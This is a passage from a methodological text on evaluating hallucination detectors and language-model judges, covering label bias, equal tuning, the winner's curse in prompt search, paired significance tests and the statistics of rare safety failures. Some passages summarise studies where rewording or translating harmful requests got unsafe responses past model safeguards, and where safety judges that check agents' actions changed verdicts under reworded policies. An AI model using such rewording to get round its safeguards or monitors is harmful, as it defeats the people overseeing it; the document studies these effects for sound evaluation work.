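Methods that draw samples are at a serious disadvantage when the samples come from a different model than the response. If model A wrote the response and model B supplies SelfCheckGPT's samples, a contradiction shows only that B would have answered differently, and B's answer may be the wrong one. Token probabilities have a similar problem, since B may assign A's text a low probability merely because A has a different style.

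Semantic entropy has a worse problem because it measures how much B's own answers to the question vary and doesn't use the stored response at all. If a dataset pairs each question with one correct and one invented answer, both get the same score. The correct and invented answers then have identical sets of scores, so the AUROC is exactly 0.5, however well the method predicts B's own errors.

OpenHalDet's results on RAGTruth fit this explanation. Each model wrote its own responses to the dataset's inputs, and GPT-4o-mini labelled them. SelfCheckGPT's entailment version scored between 60.6 and 71.3 on the four main models, higher than any score in *PARALLAX* on that dataset. But the two studies also used different models and labels, and SAPLMA, which doesn't draw samples, scored higher in OpenHalDet too, so stored text can't be the only cause.

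The advantage of stored responses is that people may already have labelled them carefully. They suit judges and other detectors that assess a text as given. For detectors that measure a model's uncertainty about its own answer, the same model has to write the answer and supply the samples, even if the new answers are labelled less carefully.

### When the labeller favours a detector

Many hallucination experiments label answers with ROUGE, a measure of word overlap with a reference answer. In *The Illusion of Progress*, Janiak, Binkowski and colleagues (2025) compared ROUGE with human judgements and found high recall but very low precision. When they replaced it with labels closer to human judgement, such as those from a language-model judge, the scores of several established detectors fell by up to 45.9 percent. They also found that simple rules based on response length could rival complex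 detectors.

Length can become a good detector when answers are labelled by their word overlap with a reference. If the reference is "Paris" and the model answers "The city you are looking for is Paris", only one of the answer's eight words matches. Precision is 1/8 and recall is 1, so the overlap score is 0.22. A labeller with a cut-off of 0.3 would call the answer false. Long answers then tend to be labelled false, and any score that rises with length seems to detect errors. Sequence log-likelihood is one such score, because it sums a term for every token.

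Counting the words in each answer takes no model calls, so every comparison can include length as a baseline. If length performs nearly as well as the new detector, the team should check the labels before crediting the method.

Label errors unrelated to a detector's score have a simpler effect, which is to pull AUROC towards 0.5. Let *a* be the share of answers labelled false that really are false, and *b* the share of answers labelled true that are really false. A detector with a true AUROC of *A* then has a measured AUROC of

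0.5 + (*a* − *b*)(*A* − 0.5).

This formula helps explain a puzzling result from Mittal and Mittal. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, their four detectors scored only 0.46 to 0.59. The labeller compared each answer's words with the options in a multiple-choice version of the test. It marked about 60 percent of answers correct, although models of this size usually get less than 30 percent right. Mittal and Mittal estimate that it marked about half of the wrong answers correct. They attribute the low scores to these labelling errors because the same detectors scored 0.69 to 0.89 on TriviaQA.

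The labeller probably explains only part of the drop. Suppose 60 of 200 answers are right, and the labeller passes all of them plus half of the 140 wrong ones. Every answer it labels false is wrong, so *a* is 1, and 70 of the 130 answers it passes are wrong, so *b* is 0.54. A detector with a true AUROC of 0.80 would still score 0.64, which is higher than any of the scores on TruthfulQA.

The questions themselves seem hard for these detectors. In OpenHalDet, with GPT-4o-mini's labels, SelfCheckGPT's entailment version, perplexity, lexical similarity and semantic entropy had AUROCs between 0.54 and 0.67 on TruthfulQA with the two smaller Llama models and Qwen3 8B. A model may repeat a learned misconception in every sample, which consistency checks miss. If the true AUROCs are in that range, the faulty labeller would reduce them to between 0.52 and 0.58, close to what Mittal and Mittal measured.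 Relabelling their stored answers would show whether this explains their results.

Correcting labels can introduce bias if one of the competing methods determines which labels are checked. Suleymanov and colleagues reviewed labels that *CourtGuard* disputed, and changed one only if three people agreed with its reasoning. In BeaverTails and ToxicChat, more than 14 percent of labels changed. The reviewers may well have been right each time, but errors that *CourtGuard* shared with the original labels remained. After the review, its lead over the reasoning judge on GPT-OSS grew from 2.1 to 3.2 points. On Llama it fell slightly further behind, so the bias was probably small.

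Lin and colleagues have a milder version of the problem. They sent a response for further human review if the first person's score, GPT-4o's score and a DeepSeek model's score differed by more than two points. The later reviewers did not see the models' scores, but mistakes that the first person shared with both models were still unlikely to be reviewed. Because GPT-4o is also one of the judges in the comparison, this procedure may have raised its kappa of 0.759, which is slightly above the best debate's 0.733. It would be fairer to review every item on which any of the compared methods disagree, and a random sample of the rest.

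## Equal tuning and a test of the remaining difference

Two methods can make the same number of calls to the same model and still be unequally tuned, because researchers tend to spend far more time improving their own detector than the baseline. Every prompt, threshold or other setting a team tries counts toward a tuning budget, which is separate from the sample budget. A method with more tuning can score higher because its settings are better, or because the team had more chances to get a lucky score.

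### Development effort as a budget

Dodge, Gururangan and colleagues (2019), in *Show Your Work*, proposed plotting performance against the number of settings tried. The curve gives the expected score of the best version found in *n* trials, estimated from all the trials a team has run:

Σ v · [P(V ≤ v)ⁿ − P(V < v)ⁿ],

where V is the score of a random trial, the sum runs over the observed scores v, and the bracket is the chance that v is the best of *n*. On one sentiment task, logistic regression, a simple classifier, beat a neural network when each had fewer than ten trials, and the network won with more. None of 50 randomly chosen papers from a 2018 language-processing conference reported everything that Dodge and colleagues recommend.

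The formula slightly underestimates the expected best score because it treats the *n* trials as draws with replacement. Tang, Lee and colleagues (2020) derived an unbiased alternative in *Showing Your Work Doesn't Always Work*. But Dodge, Gururangan and colleagues (2021) found in *Expected Validation Performance and Estimation of a Random Variable's Maximum* that biased estimators led to the fewest wrong conclusions about which model was better, so either estimator is adequate for a rough comparison.

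Neglected baselines seem to be common. *A Living Leaderboard for Graph Machine Learning* (2026) found that 67.1 percent of the papers it analysed reported a score for at least one method that was significantly below one already on record for it. The figure comes from a different field, and it may exaggerate the neglect because a record score is partly luck.

### What the best of 20 prompts gains by luck

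Suppose a team writes 20 equally good prompts for its detector, scores them all on the test set and reports the best score. Each score has an independent random error with a standard error of 2 points. The highest of 20 draws from a standard normal distribution averages 1.87, so the reported score is too high by an average of about 1.87 × 2, or 3.7 points. The score of a baseline tested with only one prompt doesn't have this upward bias.

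Only errors that differ between prompts matter here, because an unusually hard test set lowers all 20 scores together. With 200 items, one would expect a standard error of 2 points if any two prompts differed in correctness on 16 percent of the items.

Real prompts differ in quality too, so part of the winner's lead is genuine. If true quality also has a standard deviation of 2 points, the best of 20 scores 5.3 points above the average prompt, and half of that lead is luck. In general, the share due to luck is the noise variance divided by the total variance (Hu and Tang, 2026, *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*).

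They also measured the effect in loops where Qwen models rewrote their own instructions and kept any rewrite that scored higher on a small, reused set of items. The final score on that set was 13 to 20 points higher than accuracy on 600 fresh items when the set had 16 items, and 1 to 5 points higher when it had 256. Most of the rewrites after the first made the instructions worse.

*On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set* (2026) found a milder effect in conventional machine learning. Tuning on test data always raised scores, but in 35 of 40 combinations of model design and benchmark, the increase was smaller than the ordinary variation between runs. This is somewhat reassuring about older results. However, the bias always favours the tuned method, and averaging over more runs reduces only the noise.

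### How much wording changes a judge's verdicts

Rewording a prompt can change verdicts, but so can rerunning it, so a test of rewording should separate the two effects. In *JudgeSense*, Bellibatlu, Raff and Zhang (2026) gave 25 judges the same items under two equivalent instructions, such as asking whether a statement is "factually correct" or "accurate". As a control, they also repeated an instruction unchanged. Rewording lowered agreement by 18.1 percentage points more than repetition did when judges rated the coherence of summaries from 1 to 5, and by 5.7 points more when they checked facts. These averages exclude judges that often disagreed with themselves on the same prompt.

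*Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?* (Weng, Feng and Xie, 2026) ran a similar test on judges that decide whether an AI agent's actions broke a written safety policy. Three people checked that each rewritten policy kept its meaning. The last column shows how many more verdicts changed after rewording than after a rerun with the same wording.

| Judge | Verdicts that differed between reruns | Extra changes from rewording |
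|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 6.8% | 1.1% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.7% | 3.6% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 5.0% | 3.5% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1.1% | 7.6% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 6.3% | −0.8% |

GPT-5.4-mini and Gemini 3 Flash changed about the same share of verdicts in total, but nearly all of GPT-5.4-mini's changes would have happened without any rewording. GPT-5.6 Sol, the only frontier-scale judge, showed no extra changes from rewording. Stronger judges may therefore need less prompt tuning, though one model is weak evidence for this.

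Accuracy can stay the same when verdicts change, because gains on some items can cancel losses on others. In *Who Judges the Judge?* (2025), a new prompt moved about 30 percent of scores by one point, yet agreement with human scores stayed largely stable. *Measuring Opinion Bias and Sycophancy via LLM-based Persuasion* (2026) changed its judge's prompt and got the same verdict on 275 of 299 conversations. By contrast, an equivalent template reversed the majority verdict in 5 of the 20 cases that Yagubyan tested. Even harmless changes give a prompt search more noise to select from.

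The wording of test requests also affects the results. Zhou, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Single Canonical Prompts Underestimate LLM Safety's Surface-Form Sensitivity*, sent five models 370 harmful requests in a standard wording and four others, including a paraphrase and a Chinese translation. Depending on the model, 5 to 13 percent of the requests got a safe response in the standard wording but an unsafe response in at least one of the other wordings. Five reruns of the standard wording at temperature zero exposed no new failures in the two models checked, so repetition alone doesn't explain the result. Someone who tries several wordings of a new attack should therefore try as many of the plain request.

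### Tuning both sides alike

A fair procedure gives the baseline the same chances as the new method and keeps the final test items out of the search:

1. Before looking at any test results, fix the number of prompts to try, the measure for choosing among them and the target false positive rate.
2. Divide the labelled items into a tuning set and a test set, keeping different answers to the same question together.
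3. Try the same number of prompts for both methods on the tuning set and keep the best for each.
4. Choose each method's threshold on the tuning set, at the same false positive rate.
5. Run both methods on the test set and report the result, whatever it is.

The split is necessary even though nobody is training the model. *A Methodological Guide on Using Large Language Models for Reproducible Text Annotation* (2026) explains that it keeps the choice of prompt from biasing the reported score. Fresh items remove that bias on average, but scores from a small set are still noisy. Hu and Tang found that estimates of improvement from 64 fresh items were typically off by about 6 points.

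Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation*, go further and evaluate the whole search. They aim to estimate the expected performance on fresh data after running a given search with a given budget and deploying the result. This suits a claim about a method better than the score of one winning prompt does, since another team will have to run its own search.

Setting thresholds separately matters because a new wording may only make a judge stricter or more lenient. When Weng and colleagues replaced a strict policy with a lenient one, 32 to 71 percent of verdicts changed, almost all from unsafe to safe. Much of the gain from a prompt search that maximises accuracy or F1 could come from such a shift, which a different threshold would also have given the baseline.

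To aim for a false positive rate of 5 percent with 200 sound answers in the tuning set, the team puts the threshold between their tenth and eleventh highest scores. The rate on new answers will vary, with a standard error of about 1.5 points, so one method might end up at 3 percent and the other at 7. The team should report both rates and compare the methods' recall at equal false positive rates on their test curves. For a target of 1 percent, the threshold would depend on the two or three highest-scoring answers, which is too few.

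If scores are coarse, there may be no threshold that gives the target false positive rate. For example, if the target is 5 percent and a judge gives 3 percent of sound answers a 10 and another 8 percent a 9, flagging only the 10s gives 3 percent and flagging all the 9s as well gives 11 percent. Flagging every 10 and a random quarter of the 9s gives 5 percent.

### The case for a method's best settings

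People who build complicated methods may object that fixed settings hide what their methods can do. A detector with ten questions, a rule for combining the replies and a stopping rule has more to adjust than a single judge prompt. Twenty trials cover less of its possible settings, so even an equal number of trials may favour the judge. The sentiment experiment supports this objection, because the neural network was better after enough tuning.

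But tuning needs labels, and the baseline could use those too. With 200 labelled answers, a team can choose the plain judge's wording and threshold, put some of the answers in its prompt as worked examples, or train a small model to convert its scores into probabilities. If the detector still wins when both methods get the same labels and many trials, the objection was right, and Dodge and colleagues' curve will show how much tuning the win requires. A user with no labelled data can't do that tuning, so the result with fixed settings is the relevant one for them.

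### Testing the gap item by item

Suppose that after equal tuning, the baseline classifies 80 percent of 200 test items correctly and the new method 84 percent.

| | New method right | New method wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline right | 156 | 4 |
| Baseline wrong | 12 | 28 |

If the two methods had been tested on separate sets of 200 items, the standard error of the difference would be

√(0.80 × 0.20/200 + 0.84 × 0.16/200) ≈ 0.038,

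or 3.8 points, nearly as large as the gap itself. But both methods saw the same items, and on 184 of them they were both right or both wrong. Only the 12 items the new method won and the 4 it lost distinguish them. The paired standard error is

√([16/200 − (8/200)²] / 200) ≈ 0.020,

or 2.0 points. Pairing halves the uncertainty without a single extra call.

The exact McNemar's test, a paired test, gives the probability that 16 fair coin flips would split at least as unevenly as 12 to 4. That probability is p = 0.077, which misses the usual 0.05 threshold. Dividing the 4-point gap by its standard error and using the normal distribution would give about 0.04, but that approximation is unreliable with only 16 deciding items. If just one of the four losses had been a win, the exact p-value would have been 0.021. The method therefore looks promising but needs a larger test. At the same rates of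 wins and losses, a paired test would need about 385 items for an 80 percent chance of detecting the gap, while an unpaired test would need about 1,440 per method.

The p-value also assumes that nobody chose either method's prompt using these 200 items. If the new method's prompt was the best of 20 tried on them, luck alone could account for 3.7 of the 4 points.

### Variation between items and between runs

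A repeat of the experiment could give a different result because the model replies differently to the same items, or because the test contains different items. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, separates the two. For N items with k runs on each, the standard error of the paired difference is

√((D + R/k) / N),

where D is how much the true difference between the methods varies from item to item, and R is the variance between runs on a given item. More runs reduce only R's share. More items reduce both.

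Reruns on a fixed test set provide no information about D. In Wang's example, one model answers 50 of 100 true-or-false questions correctly and another answers 52. Each model gives the same answers on every run, so its score never varies, but a different 100 questions could easily reverse the order. A standard deviation over five reruns is therefore not a margin of error for the comparison.

Repeated runs can still help a great deal. Wang found that in paired comparisons of models, variation between runs was usually larger than variation between items. On HumanEval, a set of 164 coding problems, the gap between a typical pair of models must be 11 points to be significant in an unpaired test, 8 in a paired test, and only 2 to 4 in a paired test that averages over many runs. These figures are for accuracy, and detection scores may behave differently.

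In the 200-item example, D + R is 0.078. Suppose D is 0.028 and R is 0.050. The table shows some ways to use a larger budget for each method. A run is one complete use of the method, however many calls that takes.

| Items | Runs per item | Total runs | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 1 | 200 | 2.0 points |
| 200 | 5 | 1,000 | 1.4 points |
| 1,000 | 1 | 1,000 | 0.9 points |
| 20 | 50 | 1,000 | 3.8 points |

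Under this formula, new items are always better than repeats for a fixed number of runs. Repeats make sense when labelled items are scarce, as they often are when people do the labelling.

Nowak seems to give the opposite advice because he estimates a different quantity, the average self-consistency error. This is the chance that a new reply disagrees with the model's own most likely verdict on the item, whether or not that verdict is correct. For a total of B calls, he recommends about √(πB/8) items with √(8B/π) repeats each. With 1,000 calls, that is roughly 20 items and 50 repeats each, the worst row of the table.

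Estimating that quantity requires repeated calls on each item. With one call per item, the estimated disagreement is always zero, and adding more items can't correct it. With two calls on an item where the model is equally likely to say yes or no, the estimate averages 0.25, half the true value. Nowak also minimises an upper limit on the squared error rather than the error itself, so the split is only a guide even for self-consistency. His result doesn't apply to accuracy, AUROC or the gap between two methods.

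### A paired bootstrap for AUROC

McNemar's test needs right-or-wrong outcomes, while AUROC comes from comparing every faulty item with every sound one. Each item appears in many of these comparisons, so they aren't independent. The paired bootstrap handles this by resampling items:

1. Draw faulty items with replacement until there are as many as in the test set, then do the same for sound items.
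2. Keep both methods' scores with each item drawn.
3. Calculate both AUROCs on the new sample and subtract.
4. Repeat several thousand times and take the range that holds the middle 95 percent of the differences.

If the range excludes zero, the gap is statistically significant at the usual level. Resampling each method separately would lose the benefit of pairing. When several items share a source, such as two answers to one question, the team should resample them as a group. Bellibatlu and colleagues did this for pairs of passages that each judge saw in both orders. Mirzaei used a paired bootstrap over questions to compare accuracy.

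A large test set can still give an uncertain AUROC if few of its items are faulty, because each faulty item then determines a large share of the score. The table lists approximate 95 percent margins for an AUROC of 0.85.

| Faulty items | Sound items | Margin |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 190 | ±0.15 |
| 10 | 990 | ±0.15 |
| 100 | 100 | ±0.05 |
| 100 | 900 | ±0.05 |

Adding 800 sound items to the first test barely changes the margin. The same problem arises when sound items are rare, which is why the audit by Mittal and Mittal had such wide intervals. The bootstrap can't fix this because it only reuses the ten faulty items the team happened to find, and its range may be too narrow if those items are unrepresentative.

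### Testing several methods or datasets

A paper that compares three detectors with a baseline on four datasets makes 12 comparisons. If no detector is better than the baseline and the tests are independent, the chance of at least one p-value below 0.05 is 1 − 0.95¹², or 46 percent. Holm's correction keeps that chance at or below 5 percent. It compares the smallest of m p-values with 0.05/m, the next with 0.05/(m − 1) and so on, and stops at the first p-value above its limit. With p-values of 0.004, 0.015, 0.03 and 0.2, the limits are 0.0125, 0.0167, 0.025 and 0.05, so two results are significant, compared with three without the correction. The count m must include comparisons that the team ran but left out of the paper.

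Zhou and colleagues applied exact McNemar tests to 20 combinations of model and rewording. Six results remained significant after Holm's correction, and only one of those showed an increase in unsafe responses. The other 14 are weak evidence of no effect, because the median test had 26 requests whose outcome changed, enough to reliably detect only a split of about 78 to 22 percent or more uneven.

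Related models aren't independent evidence that a method helps across models. The 25 judges in *JudgeSense* come from eight vendors, and one vendor supplied seven. When Bellibatlu and colleagues treated the judges as independent, the effect of rewording exceeded their threshold for practical importance on all four tasks. When they grouped the judges by vendor, with Holm's correction, it exceeded the threshold on only two.

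### When failures are rare

Tests of a model's safeguards often find few failures or none. Kaur, in her July 2026 paper, calculates what a clean result can establish. If *n* independent prompts produce no harmful response, the 95 percent upper limit on the harm rate is

1 − 0.05^(1/n),

which is close to 3/n. For 520 prompts, the size of a widely used test set called AdvBench, the limit is 0.57 percent, or about one in 174. A model with a true rate of one in 1,000 would pass that test 59.4 percent of the time.

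The same formula applies to a detector that catches every faulty item in a small test. With 30 faulty items and no misses, the true miss rate could still be 9.5 percent.

Many test sets also contain fewer independent prompts than they seem to, because researchers write variations on a few templates. The earlier formula for correlated votes applies to prompts that share a template. With ten prompts per template and a correlation of only 0.1 between their outcomes, 520 prompts give about as much information as 274 independent ones.

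Showing that one model is safer than another can take thousands of prompts. Kaur calculates that a test needs about 3,679 prompts per model to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a fall in the harm rate from 1 percent to 0.5 percent. With 520 prompts per model, the chance is 22.6 percent. Pairing the results by prompt doesn't solve this problem. McNemar's test can't reach p < 0.05 with fewer than six prompts on which only one model fails, even if all of them favour the same model. For example, if a model fails on five of 520 prompts and a new defence prevents all five failures without causing new ones, p = 0.0625.

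One solution is to use more prompts, and another is to use a more revealing attack. Kaur imagines an attack campaign that would succeed 90 percent of the time against an unsafe model and 10 percent against a safe one. One failed campaign would provide as much evidence of safety as about 4,400 clean prompts do when testing whether the harm rate is 0.1 or 0.05 percent. Those success rates are invented, and measuring them would require one model already known to be unsafe and another known to be safe.
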